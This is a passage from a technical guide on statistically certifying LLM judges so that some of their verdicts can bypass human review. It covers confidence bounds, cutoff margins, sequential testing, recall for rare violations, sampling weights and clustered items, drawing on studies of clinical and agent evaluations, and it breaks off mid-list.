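A stricter cutoff was a much easier remedy. Chatrath and colleagues chose each cutoff on separate development cases, at a level five points above the target. A margin of 7.5 points would have qualified the GLM-5.2 system, but it would have raised human review from 10.9% to 32.0% of cases. Across all the systems and targets they examined, 46% of the chosen cutoffs qualified without a margin and 95% qualified with the five-point margin.

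A team whose lower bound falls short of the target can therefore label more items or automate fewer. The number of labels required is inversely proportional to the square of the estimate's distance above the target, so a stricter cutoff often helps even though it leaves fewer labelled items above it. In the running example, moving from the whole queue to the top 60% reduced the number of labelled items from 200 to 120 but nearly tripled the distance, from 2.0 points to 5.8.

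### A clinical system gated at 95%

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, a preprint by Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), tests a Wilson gate in detail on small calibration sets. A small language model that a hospital can run on its own machines proposes a diagnosis, and the system either accepts it or sends the case to a clinician. This decision has the same form as choosing whether to accept an automated judge's verdict or send the item to a human reviewer.

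The study used 1,605 past cases in four groups:

- MIRA-v2, with 551 emergency cases covering seven common conditions
- CDM, with 599 cases of acute abdominal pain
- VivaBench, with 274 cases from nine groups of medical specialties
- 181 liver cancer cases from the researchers' own hospital, with diagnoses confirmed by pathology

In the first three groups, the model questioned a simulated patient and ordered tests. For the liver cases, it read a fixed record. To score a case, the same model rated whether the collected evidence was sufficient for a diagnosis, with its own diagnosis and reasoning hidden. The system accepted the highest-scoring half of the cases. Qiu and colleagues fixed that share in advance, and they report that searching the calibration set for the largest passing share made the system miss its target much more often on new cases.

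The protocol has three tiers. It first tests whether a single run of the model is accurate enough. If the one-sided 95% Wilson lower bound on accuracy for the accepted cases is below the 95% target, it tests a second tier, which runs the model five times, ranks cases by how well the runs agree and takes the consensus diagnosis. If that fails too, clinicians review every case.

The calibration sets contained 300, 300, 150 and 120 cases, which left 150, 150, 75 and 60 accepted cases for computing the bound. At a 95% target, the Wilson rule allows 3 errors in 150 cases and none in 75 or 60. The exact rule would allow only 2 in 150, because a system that is exactly 95% accurate makes 3 errors or fewer in 5.5% of samples, which is above the 5% limit. No configuration passed at 95% on VivaBench, so the study reports its results there for a 90% target, which allows 3 errors in 75 cases.

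Qiu and colleagues randomly divided each group into a calibration set and a test set 200 times, with these results.

| Cases | Target | Accepted calibration cases | Errors allowed | Splits in which the single run passed | Splits sent entirely to clinicians | Reported false certification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA-v2 | 95% | 150 | 3 | 98.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| CDM | 95% | 150 | 3 | 17.5% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
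| VivaBench | 90% | 75 | 3 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Liver cancer | 95% | 60 | 0 | 28.0% | 72.0% | 0.0% |

The VivaBench failures reflect a weak system, and no number of labels would have certified either the small model or the much larger one. Even among the half of the cases with the highest scores, the small model was right only 55% of the time and the larger one 86%.

The liver cancer result is different. Over the whole group, the single run was right on 90 of the 91 highest-scoring cases, or 98.9%, but clinicians still had to review everything in 72% of splits. With 60 accepted cases, one wrong diagnosis lowers the bound to 92.9% and fails the test. If the true accuracy were 98.9%, a sample of 150 accepted cases would pass about 91% of the time. The 91 cases together would also have passed the Wilson rule, which allows one error from 87 cases onwards, though not the exact rule, which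 needs 93. Holding back a third of the group as a test set therefore made certification much harder. (The accuracy itself is less impressive than it looks. All the accepted cases had the more common of two cancers, and searching the imaging reports for cancer terms was as accurate over the whole group.)

CDM falls between these two. The single run was right on 96.7% of the top half, less than two points above the target. To have an 80% chance of certifying that accuracy, the study would have needed about 935 accepted cases, or roughly 1,870 calibration cases in all, but it had 300. In most splits the protocol moved on to five runs, which were right on 99.0% of their top half and nearly always passed. The extra runs took about five times the computation, but they made up for the shortage of labels by raising accuracy further above the target.

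When Qiu and colleagues raised the target to 98%, clinicians had to review every case in 85.5% of splits on MIRA-v2 and 88.5% on CDM. At that target, a sample of 150 accepted cases passes only if it contains no errors. A system with 98.9% accuracy exceeds the target but would produce an error-free sample of that size only 19% of the time. Qiu and colleagues did no power calculation in advance and took their sample sizes from the data available.

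The study computed its reported false certification rates, from 0.0% to 3.5%, differently from the rate that the 5% limit refers to, so they don't by themselves confirm that the limit works. It counted a false certification when a tier passed on the calibration set but its observed accuracy on the test set was below the target, then divided the count by all 200 splits, including those that certified nothing. VivaBench has a rate of zero because no tier passed there.

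The random splits also distort the comparison, because every error left out of the calibration set ends up in the test set. In CDM, the top half contained 10 errors in 300 cases. The single run passed only if about 3 or fewer of them fell in the calibration set. That left 7 or more for the test set, where 8 errors in 150 cases are enough to bring the accuracy below 95%. The seven false certifications on CDM may therefore have involved a system whose true accuracy was above the target. They probably all came from the 35 splits in which the single run passed, since the five-run tier made too few errors to miss 95% on a test set. If so, a fifth of the single run's passes were false certifications.

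The most informative evidence comes from a version of the liver records without the radiologists' conclusions. Accuracy in the top half was 94.5%, just below the target, where a gate is most likely to make mistakes. The single run passed in 1.5% of splits, and all of those failed on the test set. With a looser bound, at about 84% confidence, the false certification rate was 22.5%.

The protocol also gives a system two chances on the same calibration set, so the theoretical limit on its risk is 10% instead of 5%. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate that a Bonferroni correction would require at least 73 accepted cases without an error. The liver cancer group could not have passed under that correction because it had only 60 cases.

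### Adding labels after a near miss

The 75% cutoff in the running example failed by one verdict. If the team labels a few more items and tests again, it gets a second chance to pass by luck. Suppose the judge's true accuracy is just below 90%. The team tests it on 200 labels and, if the judge fails, adds 200 more and tests on all 400. The Wilson rule approves the judge on the first test in 5.7% of samples, and on one of the two tests in 8.7%.

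Testing after every label is worse. Such a judge passes a single planned test on 100 labels 5.8% of the time. If the team instead tests from the first label onwards and stops as soon as the judge passes, it approves the judge by the 100th label in 16.2% of samples. Nearly half of those approvals happen at the 25th label, after an error-free start. Starting again with a fresh sample also raises the risk, because it gives the judge another chance to pass. In two independent tests on 200 labels, the judge passes at least once 11% of the time.

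The error rate keeps rising for as long as the team keeps checking. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) repeated an ordinary test after every new observation at a nominal error rate of 10%, and the actual rate reached 70% after 500 observations. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), which studies leaderboards of language models, checked six equally good models 200 times at a nominal 5%. Standard methods wrongly found differences between the models in 30% to 51% of runs. Their error rates were below 4% with a single planned check, so the repeated checking caused the problem. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) points out that an analyst who collects data indefinitely and keeps only the values inside every interval so far will eventually rule out all of them, including the true one.

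The simplest remedy is to plan the looks in advance and divide the risk between them, because a team that uses the full 5% at its first look has none left for a second. If the team had planned one look at 200 labels and another at 400, each with a 2.5% risk, it would still have certified the top 60% at the first look, since the chance of 5 or fewer errors in 120 is 1.6% at 90% accuracy. At the second look, it would have about 300 labelled items above the 75% cutoff. The Wilson rule would allow up to 19 errors among them, compared with 21 at a 5% risk. If the true accuracy is 94%, the stricter limit reduces the chance of passing from about 80% to 65%.

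Other methods allow a team to check the results as often as it likes. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) contrasts an ordinary confidence interval, which is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, with a confidence sequence, which is valid at every sample size at once. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) explains how to build a test with this property from bets. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money, and each label settles a bet that the judge is better than the target. The judge passes once the money reaches 1/0.05, or 20 units.

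For a 90% target, the bet could multiply the money by 0.95/0.90 = 1.056 after each right verdict and by 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 after each wrong one. If the judge's true accuracy is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the accuracy is lower, the bet loses money on average. A gambler whose bets are never favourable has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so the risk of false certification is at most 5%, no matter when the team stops.

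Because it can be checked after every label, the test needs 56 labels to pass even if the judge is right on every item, compared with 25 for the Wilson rule and 29 for the exact one. In the running example, the judge got 115 of the top 120 items right, which leaves the test with 15.7 units. That cutoff would have passed only if the total had reached 20 at an earlier label.

In return, the team doesn't need to know the right sample size beforehand. Zhou and colleagues point out that a fixed budget can waste labels on an easy decision and run out before a hard one is settled. If the judge's true accuracy is 95%, the bet above reaches 20 units after about 180 labels on average, close to the 183 that give a planned test an 80% chance of success. But if the true accuracy is 92%, the same bet is too large and tends to lose money, even though the judge is good enough. A smaller bet, which multiplies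 the money by 0.92/0.90 when the judge is right and by 0.08/0.10 when it is wrong, would take about 1,260 labels. Because the true accuracy is unknown, Zhou and colleagues average over many bet sizes.

Some of these methods also choose which items to label. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) decides at random, as each item arrives, whether to send it to a human, and stops once its estimate of an average is precise enough. Concentrating labels on the items where the judge is unsure can slow down a betting test. Zhou and colleagues show this with a method that rarely labels items on which the judge is confident. Each label it does collect on those items has to count for many others, so a surprising label could wipe out most of the betting money. Every bet must therefore stay small, even if no surprise comes. In their simulations,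 this method needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%.

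## Rare classes and unequal errors

Suppose 5% of the items in a queue are violations, such as unsafe replies, and a judge calls every item acceptable. On 1,000 labelled items it is right about 950 times, which gives a Wilson lower bound of 0.937. The judge meets a 90% accuracy target but misses every violation. The bound is valid, but it applies to overall accuracy, which depends almost entirely on the common class.

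### Recall, precision and two other rates

Suppose the judge in the running example accepted 180 of the 200 labelled items and flagged 20 as violations, and that its 16 errors were 5 missed violations and 11 wrong flags.

| Human label | Judge accepted | Judge flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 175 | 11 | 186 |
| Violation | 5 | 9 | 14 |

Four rates describe these results:

- recall, the share of violations that the judge flags: 9/14 = 64%
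- precision, the share of flags that are right: 9/20 = 45%
- specificity, the share of acceptable items that the judge accepts: 175/186 = 94%
- the error rate among accepted items: 5/180 = 2.8%

Bounding recall limits the fraction of all violations that the judge misses, while bounding the error rate among accepted items limits the share of violations among the items that nobody reviews. Precision matters when a flag itself has consequences, for example if the team deletes flagged outputs without review. Bounding specificity limits how often acceptable items are wrongly flagged.

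Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, study legal document review, in which software ranks documents by likely relevance and people read down the list until they have found enough. They call the error rate among the unread documents "elusion". The unread documents correspond to a judge's accepted items, and an unread relevant document corresponds to a missed violation.

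### How the base rate changes the result

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 items, of which 83 are violations. The first judge finds 63 violations but wrongly flags 133 acceptable items. The second finds 47 and wrongly flags 69. The second judge has higher accuracy, at about 90% against 85%, even though it misses 36 violations and the first misses 20.

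Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. The first judge scores 81% on this measure and the second 75%, while a judge that accepts everything would score only 50%. They propose using it to choose a judge for comparing how often different models misbehave. It is less suitable for deciding what to automate, because it gives recall and specificity equal weight regardless of how serious each kind of error is.

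Recall and specificity are each measured within one true class, so they stay the same if only the mix of classes changes. Precision and the error rate among accepted items depend on that mix. The next table applies the first judge's recall (76%) and specificity (85%) to queues with other base rates.

| Base rate of violations | Accuracy | Precision | Error rate among accepted items |
|---|---|---|---|
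| 1% | 85% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 8.3% | 85% | 32% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 83% | 69% | 10.8% |

Accuracy hardly changes, but the error rate among accepted items rises from 0.3% to 10.8%. A team that certified this judge's acceptances as 90% accurate on the queue with 8.3% violations could not rely on that certificate for a queue with 30% violations.

### High accuracy with poor discrimination

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on students' faulty programs. Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so overall accuracy hid this weakness. On such data, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right 90.7% of the time, which is less often than a judge that called all feedback valid (92.5%).

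Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but recognised the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). Its accuracy on the same mix would be about 82%, so a team choosing by accuracy would reject the judge that missed the fewest errors. The task was narrow and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may do better.

Newer models show a similar pattern in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), an October preprint on auditing model answers. Eight models judged one another's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, which made 56 pairs. Choi and colleagues measure each judge's "discrimination gap", which is the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, so a judge that accepts everything has a gap of zero.

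Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but 80.5% of those answers were correct, so accepting them all would have been nearly as accurate. On a harder set of questions with images, GPT-5.5 as a judge accepted 84% of correct answers but also 40% of wrong ones. All the questions had known answers, and the study didn't test the judges on open-ended replies.

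Judges also differ in the direction of their errors. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether language models' replies respect human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant replies. With one prompt, Fanar's ratio of misses to wrong flags was about fourteen to one. ChatGPT had more wrong flags than misses. Fanar's safety filter blocked it from judging many of the violations. If a team drops such blocked items from its calibration set, it removes difficult violations and may overstate the judge's recall. The team should send these items to human reviewers and count them separately.

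### From a tolerated number of misses to a target

Suppose a queue of 10,000 items contains 100 violations, and the team skips human review for 9,000 items that the judge accepted. If 0.5% of those acceptances are wrong, the automated group is 99.5% accurate but contains 45 of the 100 violations. Even if people find every violation in the other 1,000 items, recall for the whole process is 55%.

At a base rate of 1%, giving the common label to 9,000 randomly chosen items would be about 99% accurate, so a judge could meet a target of 90% or even 99% without detecting any rare cases. The allowed error rate for accepted items has to be well below the base rate.

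A team can set this budget from the number of misses it will tolerate. If it tolerates M misses among A automated items, the accuracy target is

T = 1 − M/A

With 10 misses among 9,000 items, T is 99.89%. If the sample contains no errors, certifying that target takes 2,433 labels from the accepted items under the Wilson rule, or 2,695 under the exact rule. These samples are more than a quarter of the group, so accounting for sampling without replacement noticeably reduces the number needed, to about 2,150. Even a judge that missed only 5 violations would fail about three times in four with a sample of that size, because the sample would include at least one of the misses.

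Accepting fewer items makes the task easier. If the team automated only the 4,500 acceptances with the highest scores and still tolerated 10 misses, the target would fall to 99.78% and the exact rule would need about 1,350 labels.

A limit on recall requires the team to know the base rate, unlike a limit on the number of misses. Ten misses leave a recall of 90% if the queue contains 100 violations, but 80% if it contains only 50. A team that promises a certain recall therefore needs a bound on recall itself.

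### The labels needed to certify recall

For a bound on recall, n in the Wilson formula is the number of labelled violations. Certifying 90% recall with no misses takes 25 violations with the Wilson rule or 29 with the exact rule, the same numbers as for accuracy in "How the size of the calibration set changes the answer". At a base rate of 2%, finding 25 violations in a random sample takes an average of 1,250 labels, and finding 29 takes 1,450. A 90% chance of finding at least 29 requires about 1,800 labels.

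The 200 labels in the running example would contain only about 4 violations at that base rate. If the judge caught all 4, the lower bound on recall would be 0.60 with the Wilson formula and 0.47 with the exact one.

*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives a much larger figure for document review. Estimating recall to within five percentage points at 95% confidence requires a sample with about 385 relevant documents, which means labeling 38,500 random documents if 1% are relevant. The 385 is for the worst case, a recall near 50%, and about 140 relevant documents would give the same margin at a recall of 90%. A team that only needs to show that recall is above 90% needs even fewer if the judge misses almost nothing.

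Recall also makes it easier to choose a cutoff, because recall can only fall as a team loosens the cutoff and accepts more items, while accuracy can go up or down. A rule for recall can therefore avoid the multiple-testing corrections in "From a bound to an automated share".

In document review, people often stop as soon as their estimate of recall reaches the goal. Lewis and colleagues show that this rule can fall short. In a simple example with a goal of 50% and ten relevant documents in the sample, it achieves an average recall of about 45%. They instead fix in advance how many of the sampled relevant documents reviewers must find before stopping.

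For a judge, the rule for 90% recall with 29 labelled violations requires people to review all 29. The team ranks the queue by how likely each item is to be acceptable and places the cutoff just above the highest-ranked labelled violation. Recall falls below 90% only if none of the 29 comes from the highest-ranked tenth of all violations, which happens in 0.9²⁹ = 4.7% of samples.

With the minimum sample, people review more items than necessary. With 29 labelled violations, the rule achieves an average recall of 29/30, or 96.7%. With 200, it allows 12 misses, and average recall falls to 93.5%, so the team can automate more items. Lewis and colleagues find that collecting more than the minimum lowers the total cost of document review in almost all scenarios. That doesn't work for a queue of 10,000 items in which 2% are violations, because finding 200 violations would mean labelling every item.

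### Sampling by verdict or score

A team can find violations faster if it labels more of the items the judge flagged. Suppose the judge flags 400 of 10,000 items and accepts the other 9,600, and the team labels 100 random items from each group.

| Judge's verdict | Items in the queue | Labelled | Violations found | Items each label represents | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 100 | 45 | 4 | 180 |
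| Accepted | 9,600 | 100 | 1 | 96 | 96 |

Each labelled item needs a weight equal to the number of queue items it represents. Without weights, the judge seems to have caught 45 of 46 violations, and the Wilson bound on recall is 0.908, enough to certify 90% recall. With weights, estimated recall is 180/276, or 65%.

The weighted estimate is very uncertain. A valid lower bound on recall can combine two exact bounds, each with a 2.5% risk of being wrong. Under these bounds, at least 140 flagged items (35%) and at most 523 accepted items (5.4%) are violations, so recall could be as low as 140/663, or 21%. Labelling flagged items gives a good estimate of precision, but most of the uncertainty about recall comes from rare misses among the 9,600 accepted items. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* examines less conservative intervals for samples drawn separately from several segments of a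 collection.

Ignoring the weights distorts accuracy too, here in the opposite direction. The judge was right on 144 of the 200 labelled items, or 72%, but its weighted accuracy is 96.8%.

*Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* points out that the Wilson interval can be adapted to weighted data by replacing the variance in its derivation. A team could calculate an effective sample size by dividing p(1−p) by the estimated variance of the weighted accuracy p, then use it in place of n. The resulting bound can be badly wrong when errors are rare.

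If the team had found no violations among the 100 accepted items, one published formula would give an effective sample size of about 2,400 from only 200 labels, because its variance estimate would come entirely from the flagged items, as if the team knew the judge had missed nothing. An exact bound computed from that sample size would put accuracy at 97.2% or higher. But if 2% of the accepted items were violations, true accuracy would be about 95.9%, and a sample of 100 accepted items would still contain no violations 13% of the time.

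*Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) describes that formula and a safer method for disease surveys, where positives are also rare and weights unequal. To compute the upper limit on the rate, the safer method adds one imaginary positive with the largest weight in the sample. In the example without misses, this lowers the bound on accuracy from 97.2% to 95.0%. The paper reports that its methods appeared to guarantee coverage in simulations, while the coverage of competing methods fell far below the stated level.

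Choi and colleagues group a model's answers by the confidence it reports in them, label a random sample from each group, and weight each group's accuracy by its share of all answers. As with cutoffs, the confidence scores don't have to be correct probabilities.

How the labels are divided among groups still matters. With 200 labels on GPT-5.5's answers, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels and 2.5 points when each group got labels in proportion to its size. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so dividing the labels equally was worse than not grouping.

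A team can often avoid weights. If it plans to automate only the accepted items, it can draw a random sample from them and apply the ordinary Wilson or exact bound.

### Correcting an average score

The correction for average scores by Lee and colleagues, mentioned in "The decision: which verdicts can stand without human review", needs two rates: sensitivity q₁, the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, and specificity q₀, the share of incorrect responses that it rejects. (They treat correct responses as the positive class, so their specificity corresponds to recall for violations.) If the judge accepts a share p of all responses, the corrected share of correct responses is

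θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the judge in the earlier example, with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a reported 60% becomes (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 50%. The correction stays valid when the calibration and test sets have different proportions of correct responses, as long as the judge's error rates within each class are the same in both. A poster on the work by Lee and colleagues extends the formula to more than two classes and suggests separate corrections for groups such as short and long responses.

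Because the formula uses separate error rates, a team can choose how many labels to spend on each class. The best ratio of incorrect to correct responses is approximately

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁))

When a system is right 90% of the time, the same judge marks 84% of its responses correct. The formula then assigns about 50 of 200 labels to incorrect responses and 150 to correct ones. With a very large test set, this split lowers the standard error of the corrected score to 3.8 points, from 4.6 under an equal split. Lee and colleagues suggest getting initial estimates of q₀ and q₁ from a pilot sample of about 10 labels per class.

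In this case, however, the team would do better without the judge, because averaging the human labels on 200 random responses has a standard error of only 2.1 points. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone. If q₀ and q₁ are equal, the judge cannot help at any θ unless both are at least 85.4%. When 5% of responses are incorrect, both must be at least 95.8%, and when 2% are incorrect, at least 98.1%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena's human preferences met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

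Choi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They compared correcting the judge with labelling random answers directly, and correction would take fewer human labels in only 6 of their 56 pairs of judge and judged model. With Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5, correction would take four times as many labels as direct labelling. Correction would help most with GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, where direct labelling would take 1.45 times as many labels as correction.

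Even these figures favour the judge, because they leave out the labels needed to find responses in the rare class. Finding 50 incorrect responses takes about 500 random labels when 10% are incorrect. The team can't save effort by labelling only the responses that the judge rejected, because it would find only incorrect responses that the judge had caught, and estimated specificity would be 100%.

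To make better use of a few labels, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to 75% intervals computed from the labelled data. Estimating these rates separately for groups of items with similar judge confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The restriction can bias the estimate, which Shen and colleagues accept in order to reduce its variance. This bias is acceptable when a team reports an average, but not when it needs a bound that limits false certifications.

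### Separate bounds for each class

When a team acts on individual verdicts, it can assess accepted and flagged items separately. In the running example, the judge was right on 175 of the 180 accepted items and 9 of the 20 flagged ones. If each group gets half of the 5% risk, the Wilson bound for accepted items is 0.937. That is above a 90% target, so the team can automate the 9,000 accepted items and send the 1,000 flagged ones to people. The all-or-nothing gate automated no items because it averaged the two groups.

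At this base rate of 7%, though, labelling 9,000 random items as non-violating would probably be 93% accurate. The judge missed 5 of the 14 labelled violations in the sample, which corresponds to about 250 misses in the queue, more than a third of the violations there. The Wilson lower bound on recall is 0.43. The certificate is valid for accuracy among accepted items, but it would mislead anyone who took it as evidence that the judge catches most violations.

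Each group can also have its own accuracy target. If a missed violation is as bad as 100 extra human reviews and a wrong flag is as bad as 5, the break-even accuracy is 99% for accepted items and 80% for flagged ones. The judge in the running example falls short of both targets.

Testing the groups in a fixed order would avoid dividing the risk, as it does for cutoffs. If the team makes a separate promise about each group, it can allow a 5% risk for each, but the chance of breaking at least one promise may then approach 10%.

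Dividing the risk among many rare classes quickly becomes impractical. If a 5% risk is split equally among ten categories of harm, each gets 0.5%, and certifying 90% recall in a category takes 51 violations with no misses instead of 29. If each category made up 0.2% of the queue, the team would have to label an average of 25,500 random items to find 51 violations in a given category, but a queue of 10,000 items would contain only about 20. The team would have to combine several queues from the same source or give up the separate guarantees.

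If the team can't certify a class, people should review it. This works only for groups that the team can identify before review, such as items with a certain verdict, topic or range of scores. The team can't send reviewers "the missed violations", because it doesn't yet know which items those are. When recall is the problem, people have to review accepted items, because the misses aren't among the flagged ones. Approvals can be hard to certify, as they were in the agent evaluation in "Related items, changing queues and wrong labels".

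### A judge with no false accepts

*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* shows how much a separate bound for acceptances can help. Its judge accepted 117 of the 292 proposed resolutions, all of them good. It rejected the other 175, but 64 of those, more than a third, were also good. The judge's overall accuracy of 78.1% would fail a 90% gate, but the exact lower bound for its acceptances is 0.05^(1/117), or 97.5%, and the Wilson bound is 97.7%. A team could use the acceptances without review and have people check the rejections, which would automate 40% of the cases.

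The preprint's precision of 100% therefore supports a lower bound of about 97.5%, and only if the cases are independent. The 292 cases are not fully independent, because they are outputs from five merge tools and several can concern the same conflict. The bound also depends on the base rate of good resolutions, which was 62%. The judge rejected all 111 bad resolutions, which is compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to 2.7%. If only 20% of the resolutions in a new queue were good, that rate could lower precision to about 86%.

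The study then applied the judge to resolutions written by two language models. An automatic check found five that didn't parse as Java or declared something twice, and the judge had accepted four of them. The judge accepted at most 85 resolutions in total, so at least 4.7% of its acceptances were faulty. If the true error rate were 2.5%, about one in six samples of 85 would contain four or more errors, so the result is compatible with the bound. But it contradicts the preprint's claim that every acceptance is trustworthy. A parser could have caught these errors without human labels.

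## Related items, changing queues and wrong labels

Every binomial bound in the earlier sections assumes that the labelled items are independent, that they come from the queue the team wants to automate, and that their reference labels are correct. The formulas can't reveal a violation, because they use only the number of labelled items and the number of correct verdicts.

Choi and colleagues work out how little a team can conclude from the labels without random sampling. In the running example, the team knows that 184 verdicts are right and 16 are wrong. Any number of the other 9,800 could be right, so from the labels alone, the judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 1.84% to 99.84%. The team can say it is probably above 88% only because it drew the 200 items at random.

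### Related items and the design effect

Evaluation items often come in groups, such as several agents' attempts at the same task or several replies to one prompt. If a judge misreads a task once, it will probably misread it again, so a second label on that task adds less information than a label on a new task.

The intra-task correlation ρ measures how alike the items within a task are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than items from different tasks, and 1 if they always have the same result. With m items per task, grouping multiplies the variance of an observed rate by the design effect:

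design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) credits the idea to Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. In an extreme example from Gan and colleagues, agents attempted 13 tasks about 40 times each, for a total of 520 terminal sessions. The correlation was 0.43 and the design effect was 17.6, so the 520 sessions were equivalent to about 30 independent ones.

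When groups differ in size, large groups contribute more to the design effect. *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022) gives a version of the Wilson interval that allows for this. Suppose 11 of 20 items come from one task and the other 9 each come from a different task. At a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3.75. Using the average of 2 items per task would give only 1.5, because the average doesn't reflect that most items belong to the large group.

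A team can replace n in the Wilson formula with the effective sample size. In the running example, the top 120 items have 5 errors and pass the 90% target. At that error rate, they would need an effective sample size of at least 72 to pass. If the items came in groups of four with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the design effect would be 1.9 and the effective sample size would be 63. The lower bound would fall from 0.917 to 0.895, so the cutoff would fail.

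The correlation is also an estimate, and a poor one when there are few tasks. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to account for this by reducing the effective sample size further, using the wider t distribution in place of the normal curve. For a one-sided 95% bound on 13 tasks, this would cut the effective sample size from 30 to about 25, the smallest sample that can pass a 90% target under the Wilson rule.

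### Which correlation matters, and when

For a bound on the judge's accuracy, ρ should describe the judge's errors, but Gan and colleagues measured it on the agents' outcomes (whether each attempt succeeded). The two can differ a lot. If every attempt at a task fails and the judge recognises every failure, the outcomes are perfectly correlated but the judge makes no errors.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) computed the correlation for the quantity it estimates, the difference between two models' results on the same question. With questions grouped into 14 subjects, the median correlation was only 0.001. But each subject had about 859 questions, so even that correlation gives a design effect of nearly 1.9, and the highest correlation, 0.036, gives about 32.

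If a team draws individual items at random from a fixed queue, the bound holds for that queue no matter how the items are related. The 200 items in the running example were drawn this way, so even if all 10,000 items came from 13 tasks, the sample would represent those tasks in roughly the right proportions.

The problem arises when the team samples whole groups, for example by labelling all four replies to each of 50 prompts because that is quicker. It also arises when the team applies its cutoff to later batches with new tasks, because the 13 tasks are then a small sample.

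Groups of related items are easy to overlook. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how much judges' verdicts depend on prompt wording, took 250 relevance items from 50 topics and 250 factuality items from 125 source records. Its script initially ignored the grouping in two of its four tasks because it didn't read the field that recorded each item's source. Resampling the source records left the study's conclusions unchanged. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) treats the task as the unit of sampling and never counts repeated calls or reversed answer orders as separate observations. It also computes exact binomial bounds on individual items, but presents them as summaries that depend on the independence assumption.

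### Seven collections of agent attempts

The most detailed study of grouping in this setting, a September 2026 preprint by Gan and colleagues, covers seven collections of attempts by AI agents.

| Corpus | Test attempts | Tasks | Success rate | Correlation of outcomes | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use in customer service | 1,280 | 84 | 48% | 0.25 | 5.0 | 257 |
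| Terminal sessions | 520 | 13 | 34% | 0.43 | 17.6 | 30 |
| Live web tasks | 200 | 68 | 26% | 0.49 | 2.2 | 91 |
| Practice web pages, weak agents | 512 | 32 | 16% | 0.80 | 13.0 | 39 |
| Practice web pages, frontier agents | 256 | 32 | 26% | 0.81 | 6.7 | 38 |
| Code repair | 899 | 382 | 45% | 0.64 | 2.0 | 459 |
| Code repair, several languages | 21 | 7 | 24% | 0.00 | 1.0 | 21 |

Experts labelled the live web attempts. In the other corpora, a program determined the outcome, for example by running hidden tests on the repaired code.

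Rejections and approvals have separate bounds, each with a 5% risk, and the error budget is 10% or 20%.

The ordinary method in the study computes an exact bound at each of 40 cutoffs, treating all attempts as independent, and applies a Bonferroni correction for the search. On the practice web pages with weak agents, it certified a cutoff that rejected 98% of attempts under a 20% error budget. Gan and colleagues resampled the same 32 tasks with replacement, drawing 32 each time, and recalculated the error rate at that cutoff. The error rate exceeded the budget in 17.5% of 3,000 such draws.

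The 98% is less impressive than it sounds because only 16% of these attempts succeeded. A rule that rejected all of them would have an error rate of 16%, within the 20% budget. The cutoff was also the loosest on the list. If the 2% of attempts it did not reject were all successes, the error rate among the rest was about 14%. With an effective sample size of 39, the standard error is about 5.6 points, so the observed rate would exceed 20% in roughly 15% of draws, close to what the study found.

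The 17.5% shows that 32 tasks were too few to support a 95% guarantee, even though the ordinary method gave one. It doesn't show that the true error rate was above 20%, because resampling treats the observed error rate as the true one. Resampling one corpus also measures only how much the error rate varies between sets of tasks like those already in it, so it can't account for kinds of task that the corpus lacks.

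The failure also occurred with only one judge on one corpus. At a 10% budget, the same judge exceeded the limit in 6.9% of draws. The rate was about 2% for an untrained version of it on those attempts, and at most 3.2% for every other combination of judge and corpus.

### Resampling whole tasks

Gan and colleagues propose a method called TaskBoot, which builds the resampling into the test. A bootstrap estimates sampling error by drawing repeatedly from the observed data, and this one draws tasks instead of single attempts:

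1. Fix 40 cutoffs at evenly spaced positions in the ranking.
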